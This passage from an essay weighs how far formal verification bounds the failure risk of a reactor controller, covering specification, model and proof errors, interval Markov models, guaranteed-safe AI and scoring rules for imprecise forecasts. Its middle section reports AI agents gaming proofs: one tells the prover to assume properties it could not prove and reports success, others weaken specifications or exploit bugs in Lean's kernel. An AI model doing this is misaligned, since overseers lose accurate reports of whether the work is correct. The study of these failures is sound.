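The total is slightly worse than the 1 in 1,000 that regulators accepted at Sizewell B. Model error is the most probable of the three, but specification error now contributes more than three quarters of the total. If a reviewer could show that specification errors affect at most 1 demand in 10,000, the total would fall to 0.00031, and proof error would make up about a third of it. So improving the proof can be worthwhile once the other errors are rare or mostly harmless.

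The middle column is hard to justify, especially for model error, because a model can be almost right and still give terrible predictions. Bradley describes an example by Roman Frigg and colleagues in which the model is wrong by less than one part in a thousand at each step. The system is chaotic, so the errors grow, and after about eight steps the model can predict that a quantity is overwhelmingly likely to be below 0.5 when it is overwhelmingly likely to be above. An assessor who cannot rule out something similar in her plant has to enter 1 for model error, which raises the total to 0.2011.

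### Faults in verified systems

The best-known record of such errors is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Typical effect |
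|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Servers crashed, lost data or returned wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | Wrong programs could pass as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | The proof did not guarantee what users expected |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first row consists mainly of model errors. One server's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when it received only part of one. The server's proof also ignored memory limits, and the server crashed when a backup computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

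The last row is the best evidence that verification works. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol mistakes. In four mature, unverified systems, bug reports from a single year included 12 such mistakes.

None of the five bugs in tools and specifications made the servers misbehave. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, but the code did so anyway. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. As they point out, a verified component can fail only if it has both a bug in the code and a matching gap in the verification. This is a reason to think that many specification errors are harmless when a competent programmer wrote the code, though it is a weaker reason when an AI agent wrote the code only to satisfy the specification.

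All three systems had at least one error. If we treat them as three draws from the same population, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a probability between 0.6 and 1 that the next such system has an error. This is far above the invented interval for the reactor. Three research prototypes are poor evidence about an industrial controller, and Fonseca and colleagues advise care in generalizing. Still, an assessor who claims an upper bound of 0.3 needs to explain why her controller is so much less likely to have an error.

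Recent faults follow a similar pattern. The attack on the verified compression library, described on kirancodes.me, also crashed the library's unverified archive parser. The parser accepted a 156-byte file whose contents had a stated size of several exabytes, and ran out of memory.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a specification error in a virtual processor that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Engineers had proved in Lean that its core instructions follow the official standard. One of these instructions jumps to a computed address and should first round an odd address down to an even one. The processor leaves out the rounding, but the theorem assumed that the address was already divisible by four, so the proof never covered odd addresses. According to a comment in the source code, a newer version could prove this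 assumption. The fault may matter little in practice, since compilers almost never produce such addresses.

To bound specification error, one can deliberately break the code and see whether it still verifies, as Fonseca and colleagues did. Published standards need checking too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that one standard's definition of an arithmetic operation had a misplaced parenthesis. Another passage, read literally, gave results that differed from a leading solver's on 12,867 inputs. The project found both problems while building its verified checkers.

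To judge model error, the assessor needs to test the proof's assumptions. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker that runs inside an operating system, and reports a test of whether the compiled program behaves as the proof's model of C predicts. Keel and an unverified rival received about 64 million corrupted inputs. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the rival showed several bugs. This is good evidence, but it doesn't give a probability of failure in use, because nobody knows how often real inputs resemble the corrupted ones.

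### Who wrote the proof?

The invented upper bound of 0.0001 for proof error is the most optimistic of the three. Between late July and mid-September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five faults that let someone prove a false statement, all found with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), it gave attackers no new ability, because a malicious program that could exploit it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed another. OpenAI's internal models found the other three, which were fixed in Lean's September release (Lean, 2026). In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bogus proof that exploited a fault in how Lean handles text, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

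The three bugs that OpenAI found, like Kumar's, matter only when someone constructs an input to exploit them, so the main worry is still an AI agent rewarded for any proof that passes. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

Agents also have easier ways to cheat. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes an agent that could not prove some properties of its code, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent instead marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) likewise found that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add false assumptions, if that makes a proof go through.

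The software around a proof checker may be a bigger risk than the checker itself. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents planted defects to test the project's safeguards. None of the 44 defects aimed at the verified checkers and the translation validator got through. Fourteen of the 17 aimed at the surrounding tools, such as those that protect specifications from editing, got through. After the project fixed the gaps, its tools stopped all 17. These numbers are not error rates, because the agents chose which defects to plant.

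A second proof checker helps, but how much depends on whether the two checkers fail independently. If each has a probability of at most 0.0001 of accepting a particular false proof, independence lowers the upper bound on the probability that both accept it to 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the bound is still 0.0001, because one checker might fail whenever the other does. According to the extracts from Lean's postmortem in skybrian-links, Kumar's false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. One of the false proofs that Lean's September release blocked had passed nanoda too. Someone searching for a false proof can look for one that both checkers accept, so both can fail on the same proof even if their bugs are unrelated.

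Experts disagree about how serious soundness bugs are. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both expect more soundness bugs, but one thinks Lean users have good enough tools to spot a false proof quickly.

A small upper bound on proof error seems reasonable if an honest team wrote the proof and up-to-date tools checked it, although no record of comparable projects supports 0.0001 in particular. If the proof came from an agent under pressure to pass, I would not accept a bound that small without a human audit of the theorem and its assumptions. A bound of 0.05 would raise the total for the reactor to 0.35.

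### Tests that share the mistake

Testing the finished controller can expose any of the three errors, but it also relies on judgments. If the probability of no faults is at least 0.6999, then after 4,602 successful demands the worst-case probability of failure on the next one is about 1 in 33,500. This bound assumes that the tests represent real operation and that the testers notice every failure.

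A bug from Philipp's project shows how tests can miss an error. AI agents had written a collection of security software, and the prover had accepted all 49,280 of its proof obligations. One encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The routine passed the official tests for that version, and only the tests for larger versions exposed the bug.

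In the other case, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The opening exchange between the two computers still worked because it did not depend on those keys. The bug appeared with the first encrypted message to OpenSSH, a separately written program. If the agent had tested two copies of its own program against each other, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

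The same can happen with the reactor. If the testers feed an artificial pressure signal straight into the controller, they won't discover that the pipe to the real sensor clogs. If they also judge the results by the document the specification was based on, a mistake in that document will make wrong behaviour look right.

Tests with this flaw can even make the undetectable error more probable. Suppose the tests cannot reveal a specification error but would reveal any other. In the worst case, the assessor starts with a probability of 0.1 for a specification error alone, 0.2001 for some other error and 0.6999 for none. A long run of successes rules out the 0.2001. The probability of a specification error rises to

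0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6999) ≈ 0.125.

If that error makes the controller fail on every real demand, the probability of failure on the next demand is 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 33,500. More tests of the same kind will never reduce the 1 in 8 probability.

AI makes it easy to produce a second implementation or another set of tests, but they may contain the same mistake. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can build one wrong assumption into both. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* used separate agents to write and review specifications, but nearly all of them ran on the same model, so it does not treat their errors as independent. It suggests using a second family of models for one agent in each pair. Tests from outside the project are better evidence. For instance, the fault in SP1 Hypercube was found when somebody ran the processor standard's own test suite, which takes its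 expected answers from a reference model.

### When the upper bound is 1

Putting an upper bound below 1 on the probability of an error requires evidence that would probably have looked different if the error existed. Suppose only the author of the controller's specification has read it, and every test uses it to define success. Then there is no evidence against a specification error, and the justified upper bound on its probability is 1. The same is true of model error if nobody has compared the model with the real plant.

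One such gap raises the upper bound for the whole system to 1, whatever the other figures are. With the invented lower bounds, the reactor's interval becomes 0.02 to 1, and a better proof does not narrow it. An assessor may still feel fairly sure that the specification is right, and a precise Bayesian would ask her to put a number on that feeling. But she should present that number as her own judgment, since neither the proof nor the tests support it.

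The owner may still be able to bound the risk of an explosion. Suppose the reactor also has a mechanical relief valve that prevents an explosion whenever it opens, and good evidence shows that it would fail to open on at most 1% of the occasions when the pressure passes 80 bar. The probability of an explosion on the next such occasion is then at most 0.01, even if the controller never works. This bound holds whether or not the valve and the controller fail independently, because an explosion requires the valve to fail. However, the evidence must come from conditions like those in the plant, including whatever clogs the pipes.

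## Proving a bound for every model in a set

A relief valve limits the damage if the engineers' model of the plant is wrong. The engineers can also make that error less likely by replacing the model with a set of models, proving a bound for each one and reporting the worst bound. They did this on a small scale when they assumed that each feed valve sticks at most once in a hundred demands, since their proof then covered every probability of sticking from 0 to 0.01. The theorem now covers some of the doubt that an assessor would otherwise add to the result as model error.

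### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states in steps. At each step, somebody chooses an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys versions in which these probabilities are uncertain. In an interval Markov decision process, each move has a lower and an upper probability. Any numbers within the intervals give an ordinary model, as long as the probabilities of all moves from a state under an action add up to 1. The intervals therefore define a set of models.

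One example is the thin pipe that connects the reactor to its pressure sensor. Each day the pipe is clear, narrowed or blocked, and a blocked pipe stays blocked until its next service. The operator can flush the pipe or leave it alone. Suppose that a clear pipe left alone has these probabilities for the next day.

| State the next day | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.99 |
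| Narrowed | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Blocked | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Let V_n(s) be the highest probability the intervals allow that a pipe now in state s will be blocked within n days. This is always 1 for a blocked pipe. For the other two states, V_0 is 0, and each further day follows from the one before:

V_{n+1}(s) = min over actions a, max over allowed p, of Σ p(s′) V_n(s′).

The operator picks the action that makes a blockage least likely. An imaginary opponent, called nature, then picks the worst distribution p that the intervals allow for that state and action. If the operator follows a fixed maintenance plan, only nature has a choice. Letting nature pick the best distribution instead gives the lower bound for that plan.

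Nature cannot simply use all the upper probabilities, because they add up to more than 1. Suppose V_n is 1 for a blocked pipe, 0.2 for a narrowed one and 0.05 for a clear one. Nature first gives each outcome its lower probability, which uses 0.9101. It spends the remaining 0.0899 on the worst outcome until that reaches its upper limit, then on the next worst. "Blocked" ends up with 0.001, "narrowed" with 0.05 and "clear" with 0.949. For a clear pipe left alone, the new value is therefore

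0.001 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.949 × 0.05 ≈ 0.058.

Established verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can repeat this step for large models.

The calculation is easier if we ignore narrowing and flushing. Suppose a clear pipe becomes blocked each day with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, and engineers service it every 100 days. The worst case is a probability of 0.001 every day, so V_{n+1} = 0.001 + 0.999 V_n. The probability of a blockage within 100 days is at most 1 − 0.999^100, about 0.095, and at least 1 − 0.9999^100, about 0.010. A proof based on a single estimate of 0.0003 per day would give 0.030, less than a third of the true figure if the daily probability is 0.001.

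The intervals can come from data, from expert judgement, or from simplifying a more detailed model. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses intervals that come from simplifying a model. A computer cannot check every possible pressure separately, but it can divide the range into a finite number of cells. The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the pressure started, so it is an interval rather than a single number.

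### Fixed and changing unknowns

The intervals don't specify whether the daily chance of a blockage is a fixed but unknown number or can change from day to day. For the pipe, the answer is the same either way, because the worst case is a chance of 0.001 every day.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 result by Garud Iyengar about systems that run without a deadline. If the controller's choices depend only on the current state, letting the probabilities change between visits to a state doesn't make the worst case any worse. The result requires the intervals for different states and actions to be unrelated, so it fails when one unknown affects several intervals.

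Suppose a bug makes the controller fail if one sensor reading is too high and the next is too low. Every reading is one or the other, and the probability p that a reading is too high lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If p is the same for both readings, the probability of failure is p(1 − p), which lies between 0.09 and 0.25. If p can change between readings, the probability of failure ranges from 0.01 to 0.81. An interval Markov decision process gives the wider range, because "no high reading yet" and "last reading too high" are different states with separate intervals.

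Treating linked unknowns as separate can also make a good plan look useless. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown. A controller that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. If each action instead has its own unknown probability, both might always lead to the bad state, and the guaranteed probability of reaching the good state falls to zero.

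Allowing the unknowns to change is the cautious assumption, because it includes the case in which they stay fixed. It also often makes the bounds easier to compute, since finding the best policy for fixed unknowns is NP-hard in general. However, the bounds may be much too wide, and the assessor can learn less from experience. Suppose a hundred similar pipes run for 100 days each without a blockage. If they all have the same fixed daily chance of blockage, this record is about 8,000 times as probable at 0.0001 as at 0.001, which is strong evidence against the upper end. If the chance can change every day, it could still be 0.001 tomorrow.

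### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to apply the same method to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts: a specification of acceptable effects, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that proves a bound on the risk of breaking the specification. The definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

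A set is particularly useful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. This avoids the need for an accurate model of human psychology, but the range has to be narrow enough for some useful plan to pass. Hardly any plan will pass if the model allows the people near a robot to do anything, including throwing themselves under it.

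They also give a simple formula for doubt that stays outside the model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 0.905. But at the same ε, an AI system that acts once a second would have a guarantee below one half after 12 minutes.

Critics might object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system only needs good predictions about the situations its plan leads to and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every situation that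 could cause harm, including ones nobody planned. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more persuasively, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them where others can check them.

The largest attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven safety limits. It also called for a modelling language that could combine Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, with Knightian uncertainty, which has none. Dalrymple's reason was that some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, not even a uniform one.

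The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple no longer saw much value in funding a team to train specialized ones. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), appeared in May under a new director. It says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and it makes cybersecurity the first application.

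The plan still includes both kinds of uncertainty. Ammann lists a move "from deterministic to probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models" as one way to widen the range of systems that engineers can verify. But this is an ambition, and the programme ends in 2027. Much of the early work on verified software may not need probabilities.

### Programs with unknown probabilities

Dalrymple's thesis also raised the problem that the standard mathematics for combining probability with Knightian choice depends on the order of the steps. Running two unrelated parts of a model in a different order can change the resulting credal set, because the choice of the second unknown may depend on how the first part turned out. One suggestion in the thesis was to name the unknowns.

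Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, built a small programming language that works this way. A program can toss ordinary coins with known probabilities and "Knightian" coins whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Each Knightian coin has a name, and coins with the same name share one unknown probability, while coins with different names can have different ones. The compiler rejects programs that accidentally reuse a name when joining two parts, and the order of unrelated parts no longer affects the result.

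In one example, a fair coin chooses between two branches, and a Knightian coin in each branch decides the result. The first branch returns red or green, and the second returns red or blue. If the two Knightian coins share a name, green and blue are always equally probable. If they have different names, the result can also be red or green with probability one half each. The programmer therefore has to decide whether the unknowns are linked, a choice that is easy to overlook in a table of intervals.

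Liell-Cock and Staton also model a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal, each with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program tries both extremes for each unknown and calculates that the robot succeeds with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. This takes 4 calculations here but would take over a million for 20 unknowns. The language offers two faster methods. Interval arithmetic gives bounds that are always safe but may be too wide. Gradient search moves step by step towards a worse result but could stop before reaching the worst one, so a safety case shouldn't rely on it alone.

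*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) covers what a computer can calculate when the unknowns vary continuously. In its theory, better approximations of the inputs always lead to better approximations of the resulting interval. The theory also allows events with unclear boundaries. In one example, a sensor measures a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1. It reports "high" for any value above 0.6 and might do so by mistake for values below 0.1. The analyst wants to know whether the value is in a critical range but is not sure exactly where that range begins and ends.

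Given a high reading, the probability that the value is critical lies between 0.1 and 0.7. Fixing all the boundaries in advance gives a single probability of 0.4. The upper limit of 0.7 is valid but loose, since no choice of boundaries gives more than 0.625. The example still shows how much a single probability can depend on the choice of boundaries.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, applies sets of models to agents that learn. A Bayesian agent can go badly wrong if none of its hypotheses is true, and no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains it. An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that describe the world only partly, and picks the policy with the best worst case across the models they allow. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent records their value so its later choices stay consistent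 with its original plan.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working version, for simple repeated choices, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. It would have kept playing the second machine even if the first had paid more for a long time, because past payouts did not help predict the next one. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked the second machine.

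The other test had fixed probabilities, so the agents could learn. One machine gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of taking 1,000 points from the player. The Bayesian agent started with a probability that its world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Regret is the expected number of points an agent loses by not knowing which world it is in.

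| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster caused by a bad prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian. Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian that failed had given it too little weight. The results therefore don't show how an infra-Bayesian agent performs when the true world is not among its hypotheses, which is the problem that motivates the theory.

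### When the truth lies outside the set

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the set containing the real system. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the set as containing all the probabilities that the transitions can take. This is a reasonable mathematical definition, but an engineer still has to show that a particular set satisfies it.

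*Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) gives an invented example in which a hospital uses a fixed rule to decide who gets an expensive treatment. The paper's method puts an upper limit on the probability that a patient has a severe strain of a disease and the rule denies them treatment, "assuming all parameters lie within the credal sets". One of those sets limits the severe strain to 10% of patients. If an outbreak raises that share to 30%, the worst-case probability triples.

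Intervals estimated from data can miss the true value too. Suppose a model has 20 intervals, each from a method that captures the true value 99% of the time. The chance that all 20 capture their true values could be as low as 80%. To guarantee 99% for all 20, each interval needs a success rate of 99.95%, which makes it wider.

Wider intervals do not help if the model leaves something out. The model of the pipe covers every daily chance of clogging from 0.0001 to 0.001, but it has no state in which a technician has left the pipe's shut-off valve closed after a service. If that happened, the sensor would be useless from the first day, even though the theorem would still be true.

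The assessor therefore needs a separate bound, β, on the probability that the real system is outside the set. If the proof shows that the probability of failure is at most B for every model in the set, the overall probability of failure is at most β + (1 − β)B, by the earlier formula for a single belief. Widening the set lowers β but raises B. The next table uses invented values of β to show when widening the set is worthwhile for 100 days of operation.

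| Highest daily chance in the set | Proved worst case, B | Doubt about the set, β | Overall upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 5% | 0.140 |
| 0.002 | 0.181 | 1% | 0.190 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.011 |

In the first pair of rows, the wider set gives a worse result, even though the assessor trusts it more. In the second pair, the proved bounds are so small that almost all the remaining doubt is about the set, so making the set ten times as wide gives a much better result. Most safety-critical systems are closer to the second pair because their requirements are strict.

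The proof cannot provide β because it covers only models in the set. Ammann's plans include monitors that check whether a running system still behaves as its model predicts. Such a monitor would soon detect a pipe that clogs every week, but smaller errors would be harder to detect. For example, the probability of exactly one blockage in 1,000 days is about 37% if the daily chance is 0.001, and about 27% if it is 0.002.

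## Whether an interval reports doubt more honestly

An assessor must estimate β, the probability that the real plant lies outside the set of models, and the regulator must decide whether to trust her. Defenders of intervals often call them a more honest way to state this doubt. "Honest" can mean that a statement claims no more than the evidence supports, that it reports what the speaker believes, or that later results could show it to be wrong.

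An interval can claim no more than the evidence supports and still hide the assessor's opinion. For example, an assessor might privately think there is a 5% chance of a specification error but report an interval from 0 to 1, which no result could prove wrong.

### Matching the evidence

Intervals do best on this test. The general argument for them is that a belief should be no more definite than its evidence. They also avoid a mistake that people make when they combine distributions chosen for convenience.

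For example, the earlier bound of 0.001 on what specification errors add to the probability of failure is the product of two upper limits, 0.1 for the probability of an error and 0.01 for how often an error would cause a failure. If the assessor gives each unknown a uniform distribution up to its limit and treats the two as independent, she will find only about a 0.5% chance that their product exceeds 0.0009. She has no evidence for that reassuring figure, which comes entirely from the distributions she assumed. Bradley quotes the engineers Oberkampf and Helton, who call this kind of conclusion "grossly inappropriate" when all anyone knows about the inputs is their range.

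The interval from 0 to 0.001 avoids the mistake only if there is evidence for both 0.1 and 1 in 100. If the assessor guessed either number, the interval is just as made up as the uniform distributions.

### Rewarding a truthful number

Statisticians can give a forecaster a reason to report a single probability truthfully. The best-known method is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It penalizes the forecaster by (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

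Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an independent review will find a specification error. If she reports r, she expects a penalty of

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r².

Suppose someone believes an event has probability 0.1 and reports r. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r². This is smallest when r is 0.1, where it equals 0.09. Reporting 0.05 raises it to 0.0925, and reporting 0 raises it to 0.1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true belief always gives a better expected score than any other report.

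De Finetti came to prefer scores to bets partly because bets reward bluffing. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrate this with a bookmaker who thinks an event is 50% probable but expects the customer to think it 75% probable. The bookmaker announces 70% and hopes to sell bets at the inflated price. A forecaster graded by the Brier score has no opponent to exploit.

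For very small probabilities, however, the Brier score gives an assessor little reason to be truthful. A false report raises the expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. An assessor who believes the probability is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero expects to lose only a hundred-millionth of a point by doing so.

### Why no ordinary score does this for intervals

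The obvious way to extend the Brier score to intervals, scoring whichever end turns out better, favors the widest interval. If the review finds an error, the penalty is (1 − q)², where q is the upper probability. If it finds none, the penalty is p², where p is the lower probability. The interval from 0 to 1 therefore always gets a perfect score, and forecasters have no reason to report a narrower one.

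Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore tried adding a penalty for width, q − p. An assessor who truthfully reports the interval 0.25 to 0.75 then gets a total penalty of 9/16, whatever happens. Reporting 0.5 instead would always reduce it to 1/4, so she does better by misreporting. Changing the size of the width penalty does not solve the problem. They proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for intervals.

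Schoenfield has a short proof of a closely related result, which measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. It assumes that:

- the scores of single probabilities change continuously from worst to best;
- intervals are scored on the same scale;
- no forecast that obeys the probability axioms has a rival that does better in one outcome and at least as well in the other.

Suppose the interval 0.01 to 0.1 would score 0.3 if the review found an error. Because the scores of single probabilities cover the whole scale, some single probability would also score 0.3 then. If one of these two forecasts scored better than the other when the review found no error, it would be the better forecast overall, which the last assumption rules out. The two must therefore score the same in both cases, so an assessor who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the interval.

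Someone who wants to keep intervals has to reject an assumption, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider several candidates in *Scoring imprecise credences*. Giving up continuity would require a score that jumps almost everywhere, so that tiny changes in a forecast could change its score drastically. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either. Joyce would give up the idea that one number can measure the accuracy of an interval. Schoenfield shows that even if a set of scores replaces that number, an interval centred on 0.5 cannot be more accurate than 0.5 itself, if accuracy depends only on the probabilities given to the outcomes and on which outcome occurs.

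Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to give up strict propriety. They argue that a rational person should find her own belief acceptable but need not think every other belief is worse. They prove that any reasonable score treats an interval exactly like some single number inside it, such as its midpoint. On a midpoint score, 0.5 and the interval from 0 to 1 always tie, so the score gives no reason to report one instead of the other.

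Some defenders of intervals think the case for them concerns the quality of evidence, not accuracy. A historian may know that President Chester Arthur had mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has better evidence.

This is a reasonable defence of intervals, but if width describes evidence, a score based only on whether an error turns up cannot show whether an assessor reported the width truthfully. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out a further problem, which is that standard accuracy-based approaches let people switch between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence. Their alternative forbids arbitrary moves from a precise belief to an imprecise one, but sometimes allows the reverse.

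### Other ways to ask for an interval

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way around their own result that works for assessors who judge each report by its worst expected score. They add 1 to the Brier penalty whenever the event does not happen. If the true probability is P, an assessor who reports r then expects a penalty of 1 + r² − 2Pr. The worst case is the lowest P in her interval, so she does best by reporting that value. If they instead add 1 when the event happens, she does best by reporting the upper end.

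The regulator must use the second score only to break ties in the first. If the regulator adds the two scores together, an assessor whose true interval is 0 to 1 gets a penalty of 2 for reporting it truthfully but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5. The tie-breaking rule is hard to implement with money, because a payment for the second score must never outweigh even the slightest difference in the first.

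In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep an ordinary proper score but ask the assessor for every forecast she would find acceptable. If she accepts each forecast that is best according to at least one distribution in her set, her answers reproduce the set exactly. But if only one of those forecasts will be scored, she loses nothing by leaving some out.

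If she instead judges forecasts by their worst case, she will report only one, which for the Brier score is the point in her interval closest to 0.5. This is convenient for rare faults, because an assessor with an interval of 0.01 to 0.1 would report 0.1, the upper bound that a safety regulator needs. The regulator learns nothing about the lower bound, but may not need it.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, argue that earlier work ignored the person who will use the forecast. An assessor with a set of distributions often cannot say which of two reports would score better, because some of the distributions favour one and some the other. In their scheme, the user of the forecast, here a regulator, announces a rule for combining the distributions, such as averaging them, and pays the assessor a share of the benefit from the resulting decision.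 The assessor then has no reason to lie, but she may have no reason to report the whole set either, since reporting the midpoint is enough if the regulator always uses the midpoint.

Their solution is to choose the rule at random after she reports. Suppose her interval is 0.01 to 0.1, and the draw puts 70% of the weight on the lower end and 30% on the upper. The regulator acts on 0.037. If she had falsely reported 0.01 to 0.05, the regulator would have acted on 0.022, which is too low because the same weights give 0.037 for her real interval. Since any weights might come up, only her true interval gives the right number for all of them.

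The scheme fits licensing badly. It requires the regulator to have a different best action for each probability, but a regulator who can only grant or refuse a licence has just two actions, so many different intervals would lead to the same decision and the same payment. The assessor also has to judge her prospects using the regulator's random weights, although she gave an interval because she had no weights of her own. And a regulator with a duty to be cautious can hardly act on the lower end of an interval just because a lottery selected it.

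Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, think it makes no sense to score an interval without specifying a decision and a model of where the data come from. In their main model, the probability of the event actually varies from case to case, as in a series of tosses of differently biased coins. A decision-maker uses the forecast to choose the action whose worst case is least bad, and the forecast's score is the worst average loss that can result.

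Under this rule, no forecast does better than the true set. In any one decision problem, though, a single probability can match some sets. The true set's advantage appears only across decisions, since for every rival forecast there is at least one decision problem in which the true set does strictly better. This is a good reason to report a set when readers will use it for different purposes. A report on the controller might go to a regulator, an insurer and the plant's owner, who all stand to lose different things. However, most of the doubt about a verified system is ignorance about a fixed fact, which Fröhlich and Williamson leave open how to include in their model.

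### What could show that an interval was wrong?

Suppose the assessor reports a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 that the controller's specification contains an error. Her report is not contradicted whether or not somebody finds one. If somebody does, she can reply that she had allowed for up to a 10% chance. If nobody does, that is what she expected, though the specification may still contain an error.

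A single probability of 0.05 has nearly the same problem. It gets a definite Brier penalty, 0.9025 if the error exists and 0.0025 if it doesn't, which someone can compare with the penalty for a colleague's estimate. But one comparison is weak evidence of who was better informed. The regulator also needs an event that someone can settle, such as whether a named review team finds an error within six months.

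A series of forecasts is easier to check than a single one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If the assessor gives 40 controllers the same interval, 0.01 to 0.1, reviewers should find between 0.4 and 4 faulty specifications. This criterion makes no allowance for chance. If each controller independently had a 10% chance of a faulty specification, which is within the interval, reviewers would still find five or more about 37% of the time.

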